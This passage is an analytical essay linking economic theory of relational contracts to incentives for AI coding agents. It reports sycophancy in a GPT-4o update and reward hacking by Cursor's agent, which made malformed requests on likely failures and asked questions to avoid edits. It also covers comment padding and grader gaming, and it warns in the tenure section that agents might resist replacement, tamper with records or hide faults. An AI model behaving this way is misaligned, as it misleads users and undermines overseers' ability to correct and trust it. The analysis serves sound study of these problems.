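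The argument so far assumes that the firm judges the work perfectly. If its judgement is also distorted, the firm should rely less on judgement and more on the test. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a composite law firm whose founders knew each partner's work and divided the profits as they saw fit. As the firm grew, a committee took over the decision and began to use figures such as billable hours and fees collected. The committee avoided publishing a formula because partners would have worked to it instead of building up the firm. But many partners complained that the committee knew too little to judge their work.

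### How far promised pay can vary

Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, generalised the condition for a credible promise. Work can have many levels of quality, and either side may owe the other a payment after seeing it. If *S* is what the two sides gain together in each period and *S*₀ is what they would gain after a breakdown, then

highest promised payment − lowest promised payment ≤ (*S* − *S*₀)/*r*.

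The difference between the highest and lowest payments can't exceed what the relationship is worth to the two parties together. The bonus in Baker and colleagues' model follows the same rule, with *b* as the highest payment and zero as the lowest.

An example from Watson shows how an enforceable bonus can reduce the amount that depends on trust. A worker can put effort into one of three projects. The manager sees which one the worker chooses, but a court sees only whether a signal appears.

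| Project | Cost to worker | Revenue | Joint gain | Chance of signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 19 | 8 | 1/2 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 6 | 1/4 |
| C | 22 | 28 | 6 | 1 |

Project A is best for the two of them together, but no bonus on the signal will make the worker choose it, because the bonus would have to be at least 40 for the worker to prefer A to B and at most 22 for the worker to prefer A to C. In a one-off deal they gain at most 6.

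If the manager and worker deal with each other repeatedly, the manager can promise an extra payment for project A. Without a bonus on the signal, the extra payment must cover the worker's whole cost of 11. With an enforceable bonus of 28, the worker would expect to gain 3 from A and 6 from each of the other projects, so an extra payment of 3 is enough. Choosing A adds 2 to the joint gain in every period, which is worth 10 at a discount rate of 20 percent, so the manager can credibly promise 3 but not 11.

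Because promised pay can vary only within limits, the firm needs to get the strongest possible incentive from that variation. Levin proved that, under standard assumptions about how effort affects results, the best contract has only two levels of pay, a base payment and that payment plus a fixed bonus if performance exceeds a threshold.

To see why, suppose a publisher rates each translation from 1 to 4 and can credibly promise a bonus of at most $600.

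| Rating | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | Graduated bonus | Single bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | $200 | $0 |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | $400 | $600 |
| 4 | 40% | 10% | $600 | $600 |

With the single bonus, being careful raises the translator's expected bonus by $240, because the chance of earning $600 goes from 30 to 70 percent. With the graduated bonus, it raises it by only $200, although that scheme looks fairer. The graduated bonus weakens the incentive because it pays $200 for a rating of 2, which is more likely after careless work. The publisher should pay as much as it credibly can for a rating of 3, which is more likely after careful work.

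Levin also found that the contract needn't change from one period to the next. A firm could reward good work by promising better terms later, but paying more now provides the same incentive. Kvaløy and Olsen (2012) note in *Incentive provision when contracting is costly* that this result assumes no limits on what either side can pay. A worker who can't afford to pay anything back may need a contract that changes over time.

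### When only the firm knows its verdict

If the publisher and the translator disagree on the rating, or the publisher has reasons it can't show, the quality isn't fully observable. The publisher could then give every translation a 2 and save $600 each time, and the translator couldn't tell whether the publisher was lying.

The publisher has no reason to lie only if a bad review costs it as much as a good one. It could pay the translator $600 either way, but then the translator would have no reason to take care. It could pay the $600 to an outsider after a bad review, but the publisher and translator would want to cancel that payment and share the money. Levin's solution is to end the relationship after a bad review. The publisher then saves the $600 bonus but loses the future profit from the translator's work, so it gains nothing by lying if that profit is worth $600.

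The balance has to be fairly exact. If the future profit were worth $1,000, the publisher would pay the bonus even for poor work, to keep the translator. The publisher could correct this by raising the base payment, which would leave it with less future profit to lose. If it could immediately find another translator just as good, it would lose nothing by ending the relationship and would have no reason to be honest.

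Levin showed that, if the firm reveals its verdict after every period, the best contract still has a base payment and one fixed bonus above a threshold, and the relationship ends when performance falls short. Some disputes are therefore unavoidable. In the example, even a careful translator has a 30 percent chance of a rating below 3, so the relationship would last only three or four jobs on average, though neither side had broken a promise. When both sides can see the quality, the publisher can withhold the bonus without ending the relationship, because the translator knows the publisher isn't cheating.

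After a bad review, both sides would probably prefer to continue the relationship. But if the publisher could count on that, it would lose nothing by giving a false bad review. The publisher reviews honestly because it expects a bad review to end the relationship, even though ending it is wasteful.

### Leaving enforceable terms out on purpose

Bernheim and Whinston (1998) argue in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* that a well-designed contract may have gaps even when the parties foresaw every problem and adding another clause would have cost nothing. When a court cannot verify some part of the performance, it is often best for the contract to omit other parts that the court could easily verify.

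Suppose a restaurant orders flowers every week. A court can verify how many bunches arrive and when the restaurant pays, but not whether the florist arranged them well. If the contract allows up to two months for payment instead of requiring it within a week, the restaurant can pay promptly for good arrangements and slowly for poor ones. The florist gives up an enforceable right to prompt payment, but both may gain because the restaurant can now reward good arrangements, which it couldn't put in the contract.

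Sanga (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, explains that deliberate gaps in a contract work in a one-off deal only under fairly narrow conditions. One side has to act after seeing what the other did, and the actions left open must complement each other. In repeated dealings, Sanga's model predicts deliberate gaps only among moderately patient parties. Very patient parties would keep their promises under any contract, and very impatient ones would abuse any freedom it gave them. For moderately patient parties, a partial contract can rule out the worst behaviour and still let each side give or withhold rewards.

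To test this, Sanga collected employment contracts for executives at S&P 500 technology companies. Many contained a *noncompete*, a promise not to work for a competitor for a year or two after leaving. California courts won't enforce these promises, while courts in most other states will if the restrictions are reasonable. Noncompetes appeared in 85 percent of the contracts outside California, but also in 26 percent of those in California.

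Outside California, a departing executive typically received severance as an immediate lump sum that a court would enforce. In California, contracts with noncompetes almost always spread the payments over the noncompete period and made them conditional on the executive's compliance. Sanga argues that this condition probably makes the payments unenforceable, like the noncompetes themselves. Either side can then respond if the other breaks the agreement, the company by stopping the payments and the executive by joining a competitor.

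If Sanga is right about the law, this is good evidence that well-advised companies sometimes make payments unenforceable when they could have made them enforceable. But a California court could ignore the condition and order the company to pay. The test is also indirect. Bernheim and Whinston's theory concerns promises that nobody can prove were kept or broken, but it is easy to verify that an executive has joined a competitor, and the promise is unenforceable because of California law. Sanga also didn't observe whether the executives kept their word.

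*Strategic Incomplete Contracts* (Erkal, Wu and Roe, 2014) reports an experiment that varied how precisely quality could be verified. Buyers offered contracts to sellers for a good of variable quality, and a computer acted as the court. When the computer could enforce any level of quality, 81 percent of trades used complete contracts, and almost half reached the most efficient quality. In other sessions it could enforce only coarse differences, as a court might tell a defective product from a sound one but not grade the sound ones. In those sessions, when the same pair had an 80 percent chance of trading again, about 65 percent of trades left out even the quality terms that the computer could have enforced at no cost. When the chance was only 50 percent, most trades used complete contracts.

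Sellers in the experiment also seemed to understand the limit on credible bonuses. They tended to reject offers with bonuses so large that the buyer would have no reason to pay them. They were right on average, because buyers tended not to pay such bonuses. When the promised bonus was too small, sellers delivered poor quality.

Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023), in *More is Less*, give a more recent explanation for gaps in contracts that doesn't depend on leaving room for rewards. They argue that people treat the terms of a contract as reference points. A clause that settles what happens in one event leaves less to argue about if that event occurs. In other events, the same clause gives people one more idea of what they deserve, which can make it harder to agree on new terms. Theories based on continuing relationships can't easily explain a gap in a contract between strangers who will never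 deal with each other again, but this theory might.

### Why lasting relationships use less complete contracts

Parties can often make quality easier to verify by spending more on the contract, for example by having specialists write a detailed specification. In Kvaløy and Olsen's model, this spending raises the probability that a court can verify the quality and enforce the bonus. They find that the spending matters less in lasting relationships than in one-off deals.

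Suppose a firm promises a consultant $1,000 for good work, and a court would have a 40 percent chance of verifying that the work was good. In a one-off deal, the firm refuses to pay the full amount. The consultant could expect $400 from going to court, so the two settle for $400. The consultant foresees this and works only as hard as $400 justifies. Every improvement in the specification raises the settlement, and therefore the effort. Since the parties expect to settle for a fraction of the stated bonus, they set it as high as a court would allow.

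In a lasting relationship, the firm pays the full $1,000 and the consultant works accordingly. The specification matters only because it affects how much the firm could save by cheating. With a 40 percent chance of enforcement, cheating would save the firm $600 on average, so its promise to pay is credible if the relationship is worth at least $600 to it. If the relationship is worth more than $1,000, the promise is credible without a specification, and the firm doesn't have to pay for one.

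Kvaløy and Olsen show that bonuses in lasting relationships can rise when contracts become more expensive to write. If the extra cost falls mainly on one-off contracts, a firm that breaks its promise has a worse alternative to fall back on, so workers can trust it to pay larger bonuses. Conversely, cheaper contracts can weaken a relationship in the same way as the improved test did in Baker and colleagues' model.

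The written terms can therefore be a poor guide to how hard people work. A lasting relationship with a short contract and a small bonus may produce better work than a one-off contract with a long specification and a larger stated bonus. This is because the firm in the lasting relationship pays the bonus in full, whereas the worker on the one-off contract expects to receive only part of it.

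## User judgement as an incentive for AI agents

A human programmer who hopes for more work from the tennis club has a reason to write clear code. A coding agent usually doesn't remember earlier jobs and gains nothing from later ones, so the club's displeasure with a convoluted export has to influence it in some other way. The club can stop using the agent, which hurts its provider. The club's complaints can become training data for a later model. It can also send the work back with comments, or hope that the agent has already learned to do what good programmers do without being told.

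### When a disappointed user leaves

The provider has the stake in future trade that the agent lacks. Say the club pays $20 a month for a coding agent, and serving the club costs the provider $12 with a good model or $6 with a cheap one. Downgrading saves $6 a month but puts a monthly profit of $8 at risk. Let *d* be the probability, each month, that the club notices the worse work and leaves. The provider gains nothing by downgrading if

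8*d* ≥ 6*r*,

where *r* is the discount rate. With interest of 1 percent a month and a 5 percent chance that the club would have left anyway, *r* is about 6.3 percent, so *d* has to be only about 4.7 percent. If just one customer in 21 would leave each month because of the worse work, the provider does better to keep the good model.

Many users can't credibly threaten to take their business elsewhere. A club that needs only one export has no future business to withhold. A firm that has built its scripts, permissions and stored preferences around one agent may put up with a lot of convoluted code before it switches. A club that keeps using the agent may renew several times before it discovers the guess about the time zone. And switching doesn't help if every competing agent writes equally convoluted code.

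A provider can also switch to a cheaper model without telling its customers. The club sees each export but not which model wrote it, and even a good model sometimes writes bad code. Suppose the club approves of 70 percent of the good model's exports and 50 percent of the cheaper one's, orders one a month, and will leave if it likes fewer than seven in a year. It would miss a downgrade 39 percent of the time and would leave a provider that had changed nothing 12 percent of the time. A company that orders a thousand exports a month would notice a downgrade within weeks. A provider that can tell its customers apart therefore has the most reason to downgrade the small ones.

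Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model a provider that secretly chooses both the model and the number of tokens to spend. They point out that billing by the token rewards padding and needless "thinking" as well as downgrading. Their alternative pays the provider a share *α* of the value of the result. If *M* is the best accuracy a model can reach, and *τ* is the smallest share at which using it pays at all, the provider buys enough tokens to deliver an accuracy of

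*M*(1 − *τ*/*α*).

A provider might choose between a cheap model with *M* = 60 percent and *τ* = 0.05 and a better one with *M* = 80 percent and *τ* = 0.1. Raising the provider's share from 30 to 58 percent increases accuracy only from 50 to 55 percent, because the provider stays with the cheap model and buys more tokens. At 60 percent, the provider switches to the better model, and accuracy jumps to 67 percent.

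The club couldn't use this contract to get clear code because the contract requires a measure of quality that both sides accept. But losing dissatisfied customers also ties the provider's income to the value of its work, and the provider could respond with a similar jump. Mild pressure from users might get them more effort from the cheap model but never the better model. Sreenivas and Larson calibrated their model on open-weight language models answering mathematics and general-knowledge questions, so how strongly real customers' departures affect a provider's choice is still unknown.

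### How a reaction becomes a reward

A provider that loses a customer learns that something was wrong, but rarely learns what it was. Users' reactions to individual pieces of work are more informative, and some developers now train on them directly.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a simple case. Cursor is a code editor whose Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In a simplified version of the training, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

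0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25 percent. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate, so they accepted roughly as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mostly learned to withhold suggestions that programmers would have rejected, which helps them concentrate and would be hard to capture in a test.

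Using users' reactions as an AI agent's rewards avoids a problem with bonuses, which give users a financial reason to reject good work. A programmer who rejects a suggestion saves nothing, because the subscription costs the same either way. But users also have little reason to check the work carefully or give a verdict at all, because any improvement comes later and mostly benefits other people.

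On longer jobs, users often judge the agent's work in their next message. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team collected conversations between senior software engineers at its company and a coding assistant. A model judge labelled each reply as positive, negative or neutral towards the assistant's previous work. It had to quote the words that supported its label and choose "neutral" when in doubt. Of the replies that followed some work by the assistant, 20.0 percent were negative and only 3.5 percent were positive. The engineers complained when something was wrong and otherwise moved on to the next request.

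The team then trained a model on these conversations. Relative to the starting model, training raised the probability of producing each stretch of work that an engineer had praised and lowered it for each stretch that an engineer had rejected. The team also trained a control model to imitate all the work in the conversations, whatever the reaction. Training on the reactions raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2 to 59.8 percent, and on an internal benchmark from 14.8 to 28.1 percent.

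Discarding rejected work entirely produced a worse model than ignoring users' reactions did, probably because most of a rejected deliverable is still sound. An engineer who writes "no, revert it" may be objecting to one decision in an hour of useful work.

These results show that ordinary complaints contain a usable signal. They are weaker evidence about unverifiable quality, because the benchmarks still mostly measure whether code works. The engineers' judgement also reached the model only through a model judge, which had to recognise each complaint and separately decide whether it was fair. If the judge can't recognise why four layers of helper functions are a problem, it may mark an accurate complaint as unreasonable.

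### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of training on user approval is an update to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, made the model noticeably *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

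OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

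OpenAI repeated the mistake in its checks before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of the ones used to decide on the release specifically measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such qualitative concerns block a release.

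The testers' impression was right, though hard to turn into a check. The users' approval was also unformalised, but it rewarded the wrong thing. Someone who asks whether to quit their job and is told the plan is brilliant may sincerely give the answer a thumbs-up. They can't yet judge whether the advice was good, and a single flattering answer gives little sign that the model tells everyone much the same thing. Flattery therefore makes a bad answer more likely to be rewarded.

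In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That sounds like the right remedy, but long-term satisfaction takes months to measure and is hard to trace to a particular answer.

### Judging the work after using it

Coding products face a milder version of the same problem. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. Ten seconds is enough to see that a suggestion is irrelevant, but not to discover that it will make the program harder to change.

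GitHub originally optimised its Copilot assistant for acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions that are easy to accept but have little value. The company began to count how many accepted characters remained in the programmer's final code, and a later model raised that number by 20 percent. This measure accounts for programmers changing their minds after accepting a suggestion, but it doesn't rule out padding. An early version of GitHub's training favoured longer suggestions, and the model filled them with unnecessary comments until the developers penalised this.

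The user reactions that a provider can record differ in how much the user knows when reacting. The table shows these reactions for the tennis club's export.

| Reaction | When | Convoluted code | Guessed time zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the change | Seconds | Usually missed | Missed |
| Rates the work or replies | Minutes or hours | Caught if the user reads the code | Missed |
| Keeps, rewrites or deletes the code | Days to months | Sometimes caught | Caught if someone finds the wrong dates |
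| Cancels the subscription | Months | Reason usually unclear | Reason usually unclear |

Survival is a doubtful measure of how clear code is, since convoluted code can last because nobody dares to touch it. If the club waits two years before adding a column, the export will count as a success until then, even if its code is convoluted. Survival is a better measure of whether code has faults that force somebody to repair it.

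Cursor has applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company collects users' responses to the current model, converts them into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it for regressions. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison with the previous version, the agent's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to persist in the user's code, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These gains are small, but a company that can repeat the cycle several times a day could accumulate many of them.

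The agent also found ways to avoid bad reactions without doing better work. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the agent made a malformed request to read a file or run a command. The agent learned to make such requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, which gave users no code to dislike. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

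Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people judge the work, and that a reward which truly captures what users want will by definition produce a better model. That is true by definition, but the GPT-4o update shows that a reward based on users' judgement can fail to capture what they want. Cursor noticed the problem with clarifying questions by monitoring how often the agent edited code, so it isn't clear that users' complaints alone would have exposed it.

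Longer tasks may help. Jackson and colleagues expect users to check in less often as agents work for hours in the background, which will leave fewer reactions to train on. But each reaction will be more informative because the user will be judging a complete result. Users will still judge the work soon after delivery, so they could easily miss a fault like the guessed time zone.

### Sending the work back

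A user who is unhappy with an agent's export can reject it, explain what is wrong and ask the agent to try again, rather than wait for a better model. No third party has to agree with them. Their comment works even if the agent has no stake in the outcome, because it becomes part of the instructions for the next attempt.

METR's maintainers accepted only about four in ten of the agents' passing patches, and the agents had no chance to revise the rest. The available studies of pull requests give only indirect evidence of how many rejected patches would have become acceptable after a round or two of comments. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that 54.9 percent of the merged agent-written pull requests it examined had needed no revision. The others typically took two further commits, about the same as human work. These figures suggest little extra work, but they cover only pull requests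 that projects eventually merged.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that unmerged agent-written pull requests had received about 5 percent more review comments and 3 percent more revisions than merged ones, probably because reviewers had more to say about pull requests with problems and eventually gave up on some. In a close reading of 60 cases, *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that work tended to succeed when reviewers gave concrete feedback and each revision came closer to what they wanted. The number of review rounds by itself made little difference.

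Experiments with automated feedback avoid some of this confusion, because researchers can score the same agent's work before and after revision. In *ExecCritic* (2026), one agent writes tests and another uses the results to revise its own patch. Revision raised the share of solved SWE-bench Verified tasks from 68.3 to 72.6 percent. The result concerns bugs, which a test can describe exactly, so it doesn't show how well an agent would respond to a less exact complaint, such as "this is convoluted".

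*Opera* (2026), a study of written feedback to coding agents, suggests that wording matters. Feedback that named a change to the code improved results, while feedback that reinterpreted an error message rarely did. One small model edited its code after feedback as often as a larger one but resolved only about half of certain kinds of problem. Similarly, an agent told that the export is convoluted may make many changes but leave four of the five places that need editing untouched. "Call the existing date function directly" is a better comment, but the user has to find the function first.

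The user has to do that work. If the club accepts 40 percent of first attempts and half of later attempts, it will review an average of 2.2 versions. At ten minutes per version, a volunteer will spend an average of 22 minutes on a five-dollar export. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. It also cites evidence that many agent-written pull requests get no review.

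People who run agents often skip reviewing the agents' work. Among the merged performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, the person who ran the agent also merged its work in 81 percent of cases for Codex, 84 percent for Claude Code and 95 percent for Cursor. These merges usually happened within minutes and without a recorded review. An agent can't learn anything about a project's standards from someone who approves its work that quickly.

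The effort of explaining something to an agent is easier to justify if the agent remembers the explanation. *TellOnce* (2026) studies coding agents that store a user's corrections and apply them to later tasks. The club could explain once that it wants new code to reuse existing functions, and the agent it uses next month would start with that note.

To test such systems at scale, the researchers built a simulated user from real users' preferences. They compared it with 790 judgements about five researchers. The simulator recognised 95 percent of the occasions that called for a correction but identified the preference behind the correction only 67 percent of the time. An agent that stores the wrong preference will apply it to every later job, so users need to be able to read and edit what it has stored.

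### Terms that nobody wrote down

People rarely need every fault pointed out to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from AI safety research in which a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. The robot trained in an empty room and its reward doesn't cover vases, so it knocks over a vase that is later in its path. A human worker whose contract didn't cover vases either would walk around it.

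The worker understands that the contract contains *implied terms*, obligations that come from law, custom and common sense rather than from the written words. A worker who broke the vase might lose money, the job or a good reputation, and would probably feel ashamed. The worker also knows when the obligation doesn't apply. If the boxes hold medical equipment for badly injured patients, hardly anyone would object to a broken vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want an AI system to predict how the relevant community would judge an action in its circumstances, and to count expected disapproval against it, instead of having developers install a fixed list of norms.

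For the export, the relevant community is other programmers, who would expect the agent to look for an existing date function before writing another. Predicting such expectations was a hard research problem in 2018. Language models have since been trained on a vast amount of programmers' advice and criticism, and a current agent can usually list these conventions when asked. Stanczak and colleagues still consider context-dependent rules like these underexplored compared with broad principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

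A model can know a norm without following it. METR found that models which had gamed their graders would disavow the behaviour when asked. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI trained its models with that document in mind. GPT-4o still became sycophantic after an update because a reward favoured agreeable answers.

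Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought that external penalties, such as dismissal or a bad reputation, would be hard to transfer to AI, but that internalised ones such as guilt might have a natural counterpart. Training is the obvious way to build one. A developer can reward good habits on tasks where someone checks for them and hope they carry over to unchecked tasks.

The Qwen Team's experiment offers some evidence that training on users' reactions can improve how an agent works. After the team trained a model on engineers' reactions, a model judge scored its behaviour on SWE-bench Verified tasks that it failed to solve. Its efficiency scored 34.5 percent higher than the control model's, and its communication with the user 26.5 percent higher. It made fewer pointless retries and explained problems more clearly. The benchmark's tests reward neither habit, and the tasks didn't come from those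 engineers. On solved tasks, where behaviour was already good, the gains were at most 6.8 percent.

The evidence is limited because one model judged another and nobody asked maintainers about the code. METR's maintainers saw code quality improve between Claude models, which may also reflect norms learned in training, but greater ability could explain the improvement equally well.

### Tenure, memory and reputation

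Trained-in habits don't depend on what happens after the job, but the relational contracts that economists study do, because the worker makes an effort today to keep tomorrow's income. An agent that keeps no memory of the tennis club after the session ends has no future income to protect. Telling it that the club won't hire it again may change its behaviour, as any sentence in a prompt may, but the agent loses nothing by not being hired again.

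Some personal agents now keep an account, a mailbox and a memory for months. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, November 2026) proposes treating such an agent somewhat like an employee. Its tenure and past performance determine how much computing it may use and what it may do. A new agent can only read files. With a good record, it can progress to drafting documents, sending email and running code, but it always needs the user's approval to spend money. Part of its computing budget is withheld until it has been in service long enough.

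Su defends tenure with a version of the economists' argument. In the model, the agent receives a bonus for each verified success, and a verified failure ends the bonuses permanently. Suppose the bonus is 1 and every result is checked. Careful work succeeds 90 percent of the time and costs the agent 0.5, while careless work succeeds 60 percent of the time and costs 0.1. Careless work therefore nets the agent an average of 0.5 per job, compared with 0.4 for careful work. According to Su's formula, the agent will still work carefully if it values a payoff from the next job at least 20 percent as much as the same payoff today.

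The formula makes this look too easy because it treats careless work as certain to end the bonuses and careful work as certain to preserve them. In the model, the user sees only whether the job succeeded, so a careless agent keeps its bonuses 60 percent of the time, and a careful one loses them 10 percent of the time through bad luck. Given these probabilities, the agent has to value the next job's payoff at about 48 percent of today's. Tenure could still work, but the agent would need a considerably stronger stake in future jobs.

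Su tested the full system in a simulation of 3,000 tasks. It achieved a value per unit of cost of 16.67, compared with 7.09 for a fixed prompt and fixed resources. Removing tenure changed that figure by 0.1 percent, whereas removing the component that assigned stronger models to valuable tasks cut it by 79 percent. Su explains that the bonuses in the simulation were already large enough to make tenure redundant. The simulated agent responded to incentives because Su programmed it to, so the simulation couldn't show whether a real agent would.

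A second experiment tested two real language models on 60 office tasks with checkable answers, over 240 runs. Some prompts warned that the agent's "bonus and continued employment" depended on success. With the model and its budget held fixed, the success rate was 86.7 percent with the warning and 90 percent without it, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.62). Giving valuable tasks to a stronger model with a larger budget, and allowing a retry after a failed check, raised the success rate to 100 percent.

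This is weak evidence against threats, because three of the four kinds of task were so easy that the models always solved them, and the fourth had only 15 tasks. It is no evidence about real tenure, since the models had no jobs to lose. Extra resources helped because they made the work easier, whether or not the models cared about getting them.

The proposal also leaves the problem of unverifiable quality mostly unsolved. Su insists that variable pay depend on verified outcomes, because an agent paid for its own claims would claim success every time. A human can serve as one of the checkers, so the club's opinion of the code could count towards the agent's reputation. But the club would then have to read the code, and the provider would again have to trust the club's verdict. Reputation may be more useful as information than as a motive. A club that knows an agent's record can refuse to let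 it run code unsupervised, even if the risk of losing that privilege doesn't motivate the agent.

If tenure did come to matter to an agent, it would create a new danger. Su acknowledges that anything that makes continued operation valuable to an agent also makes termination a loss, and that a capable agent might learn to resist being replaced or to tamper with its record. The proposed safeguards include limited permissions for new agents, unpredictable checks and a reset that the user can order without negotiating. These limit the damage but can't remove the conflict, because the threat of dismissal motivates an agent only to the extent that it would avoid dismissal.

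The same stake would make an agent less likely to report its own faults. OpenAI's confessions depend on the model losing nothing by being honest. An agent that could lose its tenure over a verified failure would have a reason not to mention that it guessed the time zone, and the user might have no other way to find out before the bookings went wrong.
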